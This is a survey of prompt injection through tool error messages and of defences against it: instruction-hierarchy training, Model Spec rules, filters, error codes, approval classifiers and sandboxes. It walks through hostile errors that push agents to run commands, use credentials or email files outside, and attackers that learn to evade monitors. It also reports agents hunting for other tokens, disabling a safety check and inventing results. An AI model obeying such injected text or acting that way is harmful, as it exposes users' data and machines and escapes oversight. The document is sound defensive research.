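Wallace and colleagues introduced the idea in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues explain in *IH-Challenge* (2026) that the original order of priority was system, user, tool, and that OpenAI later added the developer between system and user. The single ranking was meant to deal with several problems. A model that puts the system message first should refuse when a user asks for its secret instructions, and one that puts tool output last should ignore commands hidden in a web page.

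Guo and colleagues also give a formal version of the rule. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. The model considers the sources in order, from system down to tool, and source i has a set Cᵢ of responses that would satisfy its instructions. After each source, the set of acceptable responses becomes

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

The symbol ∩ means the responses in both sets. Suppose a developer requires every reply to be in JSON, a structured data format, and the user asks for a list of cities. If a web page the model reads contains an instruction to answer in plain prose, the model ignores that instruction because no reply can be both JSON and plain prose. If the page instead contains an instruction to list the cities alphabetically, one reply can satisfy all three instructions, and under this rule the model should comply.

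Alphabetical order is harmless, but the rule would treat a harmful instruction the same way if it contradicted nothing above it.

### How OpenAI trains the ranking

IH-Challenge (Instruction Hierarchy Challenge) is a public dataset for teaching models the hierarchy through reinforcement learning. The basic method is to give a model two conflicting instructions and reward it for obeying the higher-ranked source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes three ways this can go wrong. The model may fail because the task is too hard, even if it understands the ranking. A second model that grades the answers may make mistakes. The model being trained may also learn the safe but useless habit of refusing everything.

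To avoid these problems, the tasks are easy apart from the conflict, and a short Python program can grade every answer. They come in four families:

| Family | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-constraint | Obey one rule from the higher source | Include the word "kiwi" in the reply |
| Multi-constraint | Obey two to six such rules at once | Reply in JSON and never reveal a PIN |
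| Input-conditioned | Find something in a message and report it in a strict format | Name the last city mentioned, on a single line |
| Anti-overrefusal | Grant a harmless request that looks forbidden | Reveal a password that is not confidential |

A language model wrote the tasks and their grading programs. The researchers tested each program on sample answers that should pass or fail, and then reviewed the tasks by hand. Each task has a gap where the lower-ranking message belongs, which an attacker model fills during training:

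1. The attacker, a model without safety guardrails, reads the higher-ranking instruction and writes a message meant to make the other model break it.
2. It tries the message on the current version of that model, sees the grade and revises the message, up to a fixed number of tries.
3. The final message goes into the gap, and the model in training writes several responses.
4. The Python program grades them, and training makes the responses that obeyed the higher source more likely.

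The attacks get harder because the attacker tests them on a model that keeps improving, even though the attacker itself never learns. The researchers also mixed in some ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, so that the model wouldn't lose those skills.

### What the training achieved

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini this way and called the result GPT-5 Mini-R. Across 16 benchmarks, its average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The table shows some of the individual results, where higher is better:

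| Test | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |

The first two rows are the most relevant to error messages, because both tests include instructions hidden in tool output. Failures fell from 56% to about zero on OpenAI's own test, but only from 12% to 9% on CyberSecEval 2, an outside benchmark that also covers other conflicts.

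OpenAI's test used a fixed set of attacks, some designed to make an agent send malicious emails. In an example OpenAI published, the user asks for the next event on a calendar, and the calendar tool's output includes an instruction to print an unrelated phrase. The original model printed the phrase, while the trained model named the event. An instruction like that is easier to recognize than a plausible fix suggested in an error message, because it has nothing to do with the user's question.

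The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for each success. Unlike a fixed test, this let the attackers learn from their failures. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5 Mini and 11.7% against the trained model, GPT-5 Mini-R, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33). With a monitor, a second copy of the model that checks each response for violations, the rate fell to 7.1%. However, the attacks were on IH-Challenge's own tasks, not on a working agent.

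The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a fixed copy of GPT-5 Mini-R. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily, though more slowly with the monitor in place. A perfect score on OpenAI's fixed test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would resist an attacker who can adapt.

The training did little harm to the model's abilities. Its scores on difficult science questions didn't change, though people preferred its chat answers somewhat less often. When the researchers left out the anti-overrefusal tasks, robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests correctly fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. In terms of the earlier break-even calculation, the model refused slightly more hostile instructions and many more honest ones. An agent trained without these tasks might resist hostile errors but fail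 to recover from genuine ones, though the researchers didn't measure recovery from failed tool calls.

Reminding a model of the hierarchy helped less after it had been through this training. The researchers tried adding the ranking to the system prompt, repeating the higher instruction after the lower one, and having a second model check or rewrite the answer. Several of these methods helped GPT-5 Mini. With GPT-5 Mini-R, small gains in robustness came with larger losses in ability, and some methods made both worse. Tenet also found that agents ignored such reminders, so adding one may not help.

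### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version is stricter about tool output than the formal rule above. Tool messages have no authority by default, and the model must treat any instructions in them as information.

People higher in the ranking can lend a tool some of their authority, though, sometimes without saying so. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to build a feature normally expects it to follow the project's README and the comments in its code. The model therefore has to judge which instructions in tool output the user would want it to follow. Under the 2025 version, it should:

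- ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task
- follow those that are clearly intended and low risk
- ask about those that might be intended but could have serious side effects
- otherwise make its best guess, and prominently mention the assumption in its final answer

The last option works better for a formatting choice than for an install command, because the command will already have run by the time the user reads the answer.

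To decide which case applies, the model should consider which tool call produced the text, how far to trust it, and how much the user knows about and controls the tool's output. OpenAI also advises developers to give the model this kind of information about each tool. For instance, the model should be more careful with a command line on someone's personal computer than with one in a disposable test environment.

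OpenAI updated the Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions and finds the chain of command, OpenAI's name for the ranking, "fundamentally unchanged". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the chain of command as updated, but gives no sign that tool output has gained authority. The old default very probably still applies, but anyone relying on its exact wording should check the current text.

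One change does affect repairs. The duty to control side effects used to be a root-level rule, which nobody could override, but Mowshowitz reports that it is now a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly set aside. This may make little practical difference, since users could already approve risky actions. An error message still can't approve them on the user's behalf.

The new version of the Model Spec also has more guidance on using context, including tool results. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes an example from the Spec in which an agent pays invoices automatically but checks with the user if the bank details have changed. This check would stop an attack like the one in the SIREN benchmark, where a false error redirects an invoice payment. Cornelißen also notes OpenAI's warning that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

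Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, businesses that build on Claude, and users. It should treat any instructions in tool results, documents, and search results as information. The constitution also allows Claude to reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but Claude should be more skeptical of an unreliable website.

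That advice is sensible for a tool that writes its own messages, but it is harder to apply to errors, because even a well-established installer can display a stranger's text without labeling it as such.

### Four error messages

The following example shows which cases these rules cover. A user asks a coding agent to get a project's tests running. Nobody has given the agent any instructions about setup commands, logins or email. The tests fail, and the agent gets one of four error messages.

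In the first, the message is only a report that a settings file is missing. It contains no instruction to rank below the user's. The agent has to decide whether the report is true, which it can do by listing the folder.

Factual claims aren't always so harmless, because an attacker can often rephrase an instruction as one. Kosman's weather service, for example, could falsely state that every request must include a private key, without telling the agent to send it. A model that had learned to ignore instructions in tool output might still send the key, because it would regard sending it as its own solution to the problem. The 2025 Spec covers this danger separately from the ranking. OpenAI warns that even a call through a reputable tool can be risky if the destination requests information that the task doesn't need. In one of its examples, a web page recommends a link that would include the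 user's tax identification number, and the model should look for a more legitimate source instead.

The second message also contains an instruction to run the project's setup command, which will create the file. This doesn't conflict with the user's request, so under the formal rule the agent should comply. Under the Spec, the message has no authority of its own. But a user who wants the tests running probably expects the agent to do routine setup, so the agent should run the command if it looks low risk.

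Hall and Engelbrecht's agent was in almost exactly this position, and running the command gave the attacker control of the machine. The project's setup notes included the same command, and the Spec lists README files among the text that users normally expect an assistant to follow. On a cautious reading, the agent would still have to consider that a stranger wrote the whole project. But to decide correctly, it had to find out what the command did, and it could not learn that from any ranking of sources.

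The third message contains an instruction to log in with credentials from the user's personal folder, on the grounds that the tests need packages from a private source. That may well be true. The user hasn't forbidden using the credentials, so under the formal rule the agent should again comply. Under the 2025 Spec, an agent should work within a scope it shares with the user, which covers the access it may use and the side effects it may cause. If it can't finish the task within that scope, it should explain the problem and ask for approval, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. Here the agent should ask, unless the user has already allowed it to use those credentials.

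The fourth message contains an instruction to email a list of the project's files to an outside address. Under the Spec, the agent should ignore it because it is clearly unrelated to running tests. The formal rule from Guo and colleagues, read literally, doesn't lead to this answer, because the agent could send the email and also run the tests, so the two instructions are compatible. Guo and colleagues obviously don't want models to obey such messages, but to get the right answer from their rule, the model has to assume that the user also wants the files to stay private. The Spec allows for this by counting a conflict with someone's implied intent as a conflict.

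| Error message | Formal rule, read literally | 2025 Model Spec | What the agent has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A settings file is missing | Does not apply | Treat it as information | Whether it is true |
| Run the project's setup command | Comply | Comply if clearly intended and low risk, otherwise ask | What the command does |
| Use credentials from the user's folder | Comply | Ask, unless the user has allowed it | Whether this is within the agreed scope |
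| Email the file list to an outsider | Comply | Ignore it | Whether it is related to the task |

An attacker can also move a message from the last row to the one above by inventing a connection to the task. Patel and Pai's main test message did this by presenting the email as a condition for regaining access to a search tool. An agent that believed the connection would have no reason to ignore the instruction. It should still stop and ask, because sending an email is a side effect, but the user then has to decide whether the claim is true.

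Developers can leave less to the agent's judgment by stating limits in advance. If a developer message forbids the agent from sending project files outside the company, the fourth instruction then conflicts with a higher-ranked source, and under the hierarchy the agent should not follow it. The same is true of the third instruction if the developer forbids the use of personal credentials.

A ban on a specific action applies no matter who suggested it, whereas a general warning to distrust tool output helps only if the model recognizes that a sentence came from an outsider. Patel and Pai thought Codex resisted manipulation because its standing instructions contained such bans, though they didn't compare Codex with and without them. But each ban also blocks legitimate repairs that need the forbidden action, and nobody can list every harmful action in advance.

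When a user copies an error into the chat and asks for help, the error becomes part of a user message rather than a tool message, so it has the user's authority. Under the 2025 Spec, the model should try to recognize text that someone has pasted without reading carefully, and treat it as if it were in quotation marks. Developers can make this easier by putting pasted errors in a clearly marked block.

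### Evidence that the ranking fails

Models don't always follow the ranking, even when two instructions plainly conflict. In *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues (2026) gave six models simple, contradictory formatting instructions, one in the system message and one in the user message. The models did not reliably obey the system message, and they often favored certain kinds of instruction wherever they appeared. Attributing an instruction to an authority or an expert influenced the models more than putting it in the system message.

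That last result is a concern for error messages, since an attacker can easily make one sound official. But the study used models from 2024 and covered conflicts between system and user, not tool output. Official details also made much less difference in Patel and Pai's experiments.

Most tests of indirect prompt injection also test the instruction hierarchy, because the attacker's text reaches the model as a tool result. When GPT-5 obeyed attacks in the INFUSE benchmark, it gave tool output authority that OpenAI says such output doesn't have. But it often treated the injected instructions as prerequisites of the user's task, so it may have learned the ranking but not detected any conflict between the instructions and the task.

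Models can also misjudge which source a message came from. One attack that Guo and colleagues tried on GPT-5 Mini-R used a fake system message that gave the attacker authority, and the trained model resisted it much better than the original. They also mention an earlier proposal to attach a learned signal for the role to every token, so the model doesn't have to rely only on markers between messages. That could make it harder for an error message to pass as a message from the developer, but it wouldn't help with a repair that openly comes from a tool and merely looks useful.

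### Later models, and what their tests leave out

Newer models follow the hierarchy more reliably. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on the hierarchy and 97.13% of indirect injections, so nearly 3% of the indirect injections still succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

OpenAI also measures how consistently its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI reports progress on the chain of command in particular, but the totals also cover areas such as tone and personality, so they are weak evidence of how the models treat tool output.

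Fixed tests are becoming less useful for measuring progress. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI therefore used self-play to train an automated attacker to find weaknesses, so that the company could fix them before releasing a model widely. Guo and colleagues had similarly suggested training the attacker and defender at the same time.

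No published test of the instruction hierarchy appears to report results for error messages. None of the 19 basic tasks in IH-Challenge involves a failed tool call. Most concern the wording or format of a reply, or a secret the model has to keep. Training on these simple tasks improved resistance to quite different attacks, so the ranking may still carry over to errors. However, the tasks mainly teach a model what to do when a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one. The anti-overrefusal tasks also reward the model for granting harmless requests that look suspicious, which is useful in general but could make it more willing to accept a plausible repair suggested in an error message.

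Researchers could add tool errors to this kind of training fairly easily. A developer message might forbid the agent from contacting outside addresses. A tool would then fail and return an error message suggesting either an honest repair or one that broke the ban. A short program could check whether the agent finished the task and whether it contacted a forbidden address. This would cover the third and fourth messages above when someone has stated a limit.

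The setup command is a harder case because no instruction forbids it, and whether the agent should run it depends on what the command does and how much risk the user would accept. Guo and colleagues left out tasks that a simple program can't grade, because ambiguous grades would let the model earn rewards without learning the ranking. Training an agent to judge repairs would require grading those ambiguous cases, perhaps by running each suggested command in an isolated environment and penalizing the agent for any damage the command caused. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the similar aim of having models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

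## Rewriting error messages before the model reads them

Tool authors and agent developers who can't retrain a model can still control the error messages it reads. They can leave a message unchanged, separate a short error code from the advice, delete the suggested next step, or replace that step with a sentence from a list they trust.

Deleting or replacing the next step that an error message suggests removes the part most useful to an attacker, and can also help when there is no attack. But some repairs depend on the original advice, and the filter with the best evidence has never been tested against an attacker.

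### Who can change what

| Treatment | What the model reads | Who can do it | What an attacker can still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the message through | The full text | Nobody has to do anything | Everything the attacker could write before |
| Separate codes from advice | A code from a fixed list, with any explanation in its own field | The tool's author, with support in the harness | The choice of code, and the explanation if the model sees it |
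| Delete the next step | The cause | Either the tool's author or the agent's developer | The wording of the cause |
| Replace the next step | A sentence that the author or developer wrote in advance | Either | Which sentence the model gets, and the cause if the model sees it |

A tool's author is better placed than the agent's developer to keep outsiders' words separate, because the author can see which words are fixed in the code and which came from a stranger, while the developer receives the error as finished text. But the author can't see whether the agent has a terminal or is allowed to log in. The developer knows what the agent can do, and so is better placed to decide which repairs are available. If the tool's author is the attacker, as with the hostile calculator described earlier, only the developer's changes can help.

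Developers can make these changes in several places, which Woo and colleagues surveyed in October 2026. LangChain, a framework for building agents, has components that handle tool errors. OpenAI's agent software lets a developer supply a function that turns a failure into a message for the model, and an Amazon gateway can intercept a tool's response before it reaches the agent. Claude Code can run a developer's script that adds context after a failed call, but this doesn't remove an attacker's text. Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of the error handlers in agent frameworks.

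Any rewriting method has to cover more than the results a server marks as errors, as the false bug reports in Sentry showed. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) caused 21 harmless failures on ten MCP servers, and three of the failures looked like successes in the results the servers returned.

### The official advice

Official guidance encourages tool authors to include next steps in error messages. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, for example, recommends that errors describe specific improvements instead of giving opaque codes or tracebacks (a program's record of where it failed). Xu and Wu point out that neither this guide nor the Model Context Protocol specification covers who can act on the suggested improvement.

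The specification requires servers to sanitize their outputs and recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model. But the automatic check it describes compares structured data with a format declared in advance, which free text doesn't have. Mehan adds that the official TypeScript kit skips this check for results marked as errors. A tool author and an agent developer could therefore both follow the guidance and still pass a stranger's instruction to the model.

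### Honest advice that an agent can't use

Next steps in error messages can also do harm when no one is trying to deceive the model. In Xu and Wu's survey, 67 credential errors included a next step, and 62 of those steps required running a terminal command, changing a configuration or visiting a web page. A coding agent may be able to do these things, but an agent in a chat application often can't.

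The experiment described earlier tested this in 168 scenarios, 24 for each of seven types of failure. Each scenario had six error texts, and each of the five models ran every combination three times, for a total of 15,120 runs. In the expired-credential scenarios, the service had no active login session. The agent could recover by calling the service's login tool with credentials from earlier in the conversation, then repeating the failed call.

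When the error gave only the cause, the agents recovered 82% of the time. When it also included an honest instruction to run a terminal command, which these agents couldn't do, recovery fell to 45%:

| Model | Cause only | Cause and terminal command | Loss in points | Command deleted by a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 18 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 35 | 89% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 39 | 76% |
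| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% | 69 | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% | 26 | 85% |
| Average | 82% | 45% | 37 | 82% |

GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the newest models, almost always gave up. In most of these runs, its last message left the user to fix the problem, for example by asking them to sign in, even though the model had a login tool. Xu and Wu connect this to statements by OpenAI and Anthropic that their newest models give more weight to written instructions. The connection is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

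The security implications are also unclear. A model that stops when it can't carry out an instruction is safe from that instruction, but the same deference could be dangerous when the model can carry it out.

The loss of 37 points applies only when the agent has another way to log in. Of the 62 steps in the survey that called for something outside the server's tools, 12 came from servers with a tool that could have made the repair. An agent with only the other servers' tools could not have made the repair, whatever the error contained.

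### Deleting the next step

Xu and Wu also tested a simple filter, whose results are in the last column above. They gave GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the five models, a short prompt to remove every sentence about what to do next, keep every sentence about what went wrong, and add nothing. They ran the filter on the 96 expired-credential errors that included a next step, and it reduced each one to exactly the cause. When the deleted step had been correct, average recovery fell by less than two points, which could easily be due to chance.

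The filter was less exact on real messages. In 764 of the survey's messages, the next step could be separated from the cause. The filter removed the step from 752 of these, but kept the rest word for word in only 548. Running it on all 949 messages with a next step cost nine cents.

Deletion could be much more expensive for other failures. The experiment includes errors with and without a next step for each type, which gives an estimate of what a perfect filter would do:

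| Failure and deleted step | Recovery with the step | Recovery with the cause only | Effect of deletion in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit: repeat a named call | 88% | 5% | −83 |
| Rate limit: wait before retrying | 6% | 5% | −1 |
| Missing permission: call the login tool | 53% | 0% | −53 |
| Missing permission: authorize again | 28% | 0% | −28 |
| Expired credentials: call the login tool | 84% | 82% | −2 |
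| Expired credentials: run a terminal command | 45% | 82% | +37 |

The first four rows are inferences, because Xu and Wu tested the filter only on expired credentials. They reach the same conclusion and recommend the filter for credential errors, where the cause already indicates the repair.

These losses depend on how good the advice is. In the survey, 20 of the 30 next steps for rate limits were to wait and retry, without naming the call to repeat. Deleting those would do almost no harm. But Xu and Wu also advise tool authors to name the call, and if authors do that, a filter will delete advice worth 83 points. Their two remedies conflict when the tool's author and the agent's developer apply them separately.

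Assuming no attacks, filtering every error would help as much as it hurt if the agent met a little over two unusable terminal commands for each rate-limit error that contained the right call. By the earlier break-even estimate, deleting the next steps in rate-limit errors would also be worthwhile if more than 2.7% of them were hostile, provided the filter caught all of the hostile ones.

The drawbacks of rewriting error messages are probably different for coding agents. An agent with a terminal can often use the command in an error message, as in the earlier example of the missing settings file. Without it, the agent would have to look for the setup command in the project's documentation.

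### When the filter reads an attacker's text

The filter test included no malicious error messages. In an attack, the filtering model also has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to manipulate both the filter and the agent.

Some evidence comes from filters for other kinds of injection. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested a model placed between GPT-4o and its tools to remove suspicious instructions from every result. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 58% to zero. GPT-4o completed fewer tasks when nobody was attacking (74%, down from 83%) but more under attack (69%, up from 50%). On another benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 69% to 16%.

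Bhagwatkar and colleagues took their zero as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy. They then built an attacker that revises its wording to get past the defense, and report that it exposed failures the fixed attacks had missed.

Another filter, PromptArmor, has a model find injected passages and then deletes them. Its measured performance can depend heavily on the test. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo, though Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce their results. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested it on models that write and answer questions about documents. Across 17 kinds of injected instruction, the models complied 66.3% of the time on average, the worst result of the three defenses compared. The tasks and attacks were quite different, so neither figure is a good guide to error messages.

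Developers can filter error messages without exposing a second chat model to the attack. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a filter that uses only fixed rules to remove false role markers, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's account has changed. One rule matches the template that a benchmark uses for its injections, which real attackers have no reason to use. *CommandSans* (2025) reports cutting the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 34% to 3% with a small classifier that removes instructions directed at AI systems. Error messages can be harder to classify because an instruction to run a setup command may be meant equally for a human developer and an agent.

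Even a filter that follows its rules perfectly can let manipulation through. Xu and Wu's prompt keeps every sentence about what went wrong, so it would miss an instruction rephrased as a factual claim, as in the earlier weather service example. One step in Lin and colleagues' defense turns commands into neutral statements, which removes the pressure but may leave the suggestion. In Hall and Engelbrecht's repository, deleting the command from the error wouldn't have removed it from the setup notes.

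Filters can also remove too much. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) built 89 terminal tasks in which the agent finds two instructions in the same file or command output, one necessary for the task and one irrelevant. Each agent's score was the rate at which it used the necessary instruction multiplied by the rate at which it ignored the irrelevant one. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 72%, while GPT-5.5 scored only 23%, mainly because it carried out most of the irrelevant instructions. Six defenses against prompt injection reduced that behavior, but they also suppressed the instructions the agents needed. A filter that deletes instructions because of their grammar has the same problem.

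Developers can at least limit what a compromised filter can do. The filtering model should have no tools, and it doesn't need to write the text that the agent reads. The harness can number the sentences in an error, have the filter list the ones to delete, and delete them itself. The filter can then still miss a hostile sentence or remove a useful one, but it can't add a new one. This would also avoid the small wording changes that Xu and Wu's filter made to real messages.

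### Codes for the harness

A more thorough approach is to have the tool return separate fields that a program can check. An existing web standard does this by giving each problem a fixed identifier alongside an explanation for people. Programs that follow the standard should not rely on the explanation.

MCP has no standard code for the cause of an ordinary tool failure. In Mehan's 21 cases, the fixed fields showed that something had failed in 18 and indicated a broad kind of response in eight, but never identified the specific cause. The error text identified it in 19. So for now, a harness that chooses its own response has to interpret the text.

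A code may not help the model much by itself. Mehan asked two small models to choose a kind of response to an error, such as correcting the request or logging in. A Llama model with about 3 billion parameters made the preferred choice in 42 of 105 trials with the original errors, in 39 with a code added, and in all 105 when the message also gave the right action in a sentence. A smaller Qwen model did poorly throughout. Larger models might make better use of codes, but codes are more useful to the harness than to the model.

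In Mehan's design, the harness checks the error code, looks up how to respond in its own table, and stops if it doesn't recognize the code. If Kosman's hostile weather service had to use such codes, it could report that a login was required, and the harness would start the login procedure its developer had chosen. The service couldn't ask for the user's private key, because there would be no code for that request.

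The server can still send a false code. Mehan warns that a harness shouldn't automatically trust a server's codes or its claims about whether repeating a call is safe. A false report of a temporary failure could make an agent pay the same invoice twice. But the attacker can only choose from the developer's list of responses, and the developer can leave dangerous ones off it.

Sometimes the model needs more than an error code to correct a failed call. In fredericbarthelet's flight-booking example, it needed the current date, which can go in a date field that leaves no room for an instruction. If an error has to identify a faulty argument, the harness can accept only names from the tool's declared list of inputs. A free-text field would again let the error carry instructions to the model.

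### Replacing the step from a trusted list

Without standard codes, an agent's developer can still write a response for each type of failure. The harness knows which tool the agent called, so it can name the call to repeat without using any of the server's words. A list based on the seven failures in Xu and Wu's experiment might look like this:

| Failure | What the harness tells the model | Risk if the error is false |
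|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Call the same tool again, after the harness has waited | A repeated payment or message, so only for calls that are safe to repeat |
| Expired credentials | Call the login tool the developer chose for this service | An unnecessary login |
| Missing permission | Stop and tell the user, unless the developer has approved a login | An unfinished task |
| Fault in the agent's own call | Check the call against the tool's description | A wasted attempt |
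| Anything else | The call failed | An unfinished task |

For errors from an untrusted source, the developer could use the last sentence every time. Xu and Wu's experiment included a similar notice, just "Operation failed." Averaged equally over the seven types, agents recovered 67% of the time with this notice, compared with 62% when given the true cause.

Rate limits account for this. Agents recovered from them 59% of the time with the bare notice but only 5% of the time when they knew the cause. Many that got the bare notice probably just tried again, which a real service might not allow. Without the rate-limit scenarios, recovery averaged 68% with the bare notice and 71% with the cause. The difference is still small, but all the repairs in the experiment were simple. A coding agent that learned only that its program had failed would have to find the fault some other way.

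The hardest part of using such a list is identifying the failure. Woo and colleagues built a system that does this by applying rules to the words in the error text. It sorts failures into temporary ones, ones the agent can fix by changing its call, and ones the agent can't fix, then adds one of three prepared sentences. On a benchmark the rules had not been written for, the system gave the correct sentence for 29.8% of visible errors, a wrong one for 3.9%, and none for the rest. An attacker who knew the rules could choose words that produce a particular sentence, such as advice to retry, but could not make the system add a new one.

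A prepared sentence can also make an agent more honest about failure. In a small test with a coding agent, a data service refused access because the agent had no token. The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the system on, but wrote a file of invented results in 5 of 12 runs with it off.

### Moving the error into the user's turn

The system that Woo and colleagues tested also repeats the error in a new user turn. It leaves the failed call and the original error in the conversation and adds a note after them with the tool's name, the call's arguments, the full error text and the prepared sentence. The note is present only for the model's next decision.

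They tested the system on ToolMaze, a benchmark that makes tools fail on purpose. The table shows the share of tasks passed:

| Failure | 7–8B models, off | 7–8B models, on | 32–70B models, off | 32–70B models, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 60% | 83% | 86% |
| Temporary | 3% | 28% | 45% | 55% |
| Permanent | 48% | 51% | 51% | 62% |

Across the two kinds of failure, success rose by 14.2 points in the smaller models and 10.5 in the larger ones. When a failure is permanent, an agent passes by stopping as it should rather than by finishing the task. On a second benchmark with longer tasks, the system made no measurable difference.

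Both the advice and its position contributed to the improvement. In controlled comparisons, the same advice worked better in a new user turn than in the tool message for five of seven smaller models and five of six larger ones. Bui also adds guidance to the conversation just before the model makes a decision. According to Woo and colleagues, such reminders worked better in the user role than in the system role in Bui's early experiments.

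The note also repeats the tool's words, which is dangerous because it gives them the user's rank in the instruction hierarchy, as if the user had pasted the error into the chat. A model that follows the hierarchy well could then be more likely to obey a hostile next step in the error, because the harness has presented it as part of a user message. The note doesn't mark where the error text ends, so nothing separates an attacker's last sentence from the developer's advice.

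Woo and colleagues acknowledge in one sentence of their limitations that an error containing instructions could exploit the more trusted role, and that they did not evaluate this. Their tests therefore show how much recovery improved, but not how much more often attacks would succeed.

A developer may not need to accept the risk. Woo and colleagues also tested a version that was given the exact type of every failure and put the prepared sentence in the ordinary tool message. It beat the system that used the user turn by 16.8 points in the smaller models and 18.5 in the larger ones. The failure types came from the researchers, who had planted the failures, so no real harness would have such complete information. Still, the result suggests that identifying the failure correctly can help more than moving the advice.

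The note could also leave out the error, since the original is still in the tool message above it. The user turn would then contain only the tool's name and the developer's sentence. Nobody seems to have tested whether this keeps the improvement. Researchers could compare notes that quote the error with notes that don't, using both genuine and malicious errors, and measure the recovery rate and attack success rate for each.

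## Limiting what an agent can do after an error

Training and filters are meant to keep the model from following a hostile error message. Neither is reliable, so an agent also needs limits that hold even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. The harness or the operating system enforces these limits, whereas the written bans that may have protected Codex in Patel and Pai's tests depend on the model obeying them. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows.

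The best protection against a harmful command that looks harmless is to limit what it can reach while it runs, especially over the network. Checks done before it runs are more likely to let it through.

### Approval before risky actions

The simplest safeguard is for the harness to ask the user before running a command. This can stop almost any attack, but only if the user notices something wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

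In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests fatigue. People may be more careful with their own code than in this test.

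The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. According to Anthropic, auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions. Reading files and editing the project mostly need no review, while most other actions do. By default, the classifier blocks commands that download and execute code or send sensitive data to outside destinations, but it lets the agent install packages that the project already lists as dependencies.

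The harness gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes tool results and the agent's explanations. A hostile error message therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a hijacked agent can't justify its actions to the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the drawback is that the classifier can't always tell where the agent got a name or value.

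An earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what the user authorized. The last group is small but the most relevant to repairs. Examples from Anthropic's incident log, neither of which involved an attack, include an agent that hit a login error and began searching for other access tokens, and one that repeated a failed deployment with a safety check turned off.

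A wrongly blocked action usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the refusal and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Codex normally asks the user for approval when a command needs to go beyond its sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands. Users can send those requests to a reviewing model instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720, which would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three.

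The reviewer refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. But Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

Anthropic commissioned an outside test with 72 injection scenarios, each run ten times. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, a setting that also keeps the sandbox on. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

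### Lists of allowed commands

A list of allowed commands lets the agent run those commands without asking for approval. OpenAI describes rules for Codex that allow commands to run outside the sandbox, forbid them or require approval, depending on how the command begins. Claude Code has similar rules, and its mode for unattended work blocks any action that would otherwise need approval.

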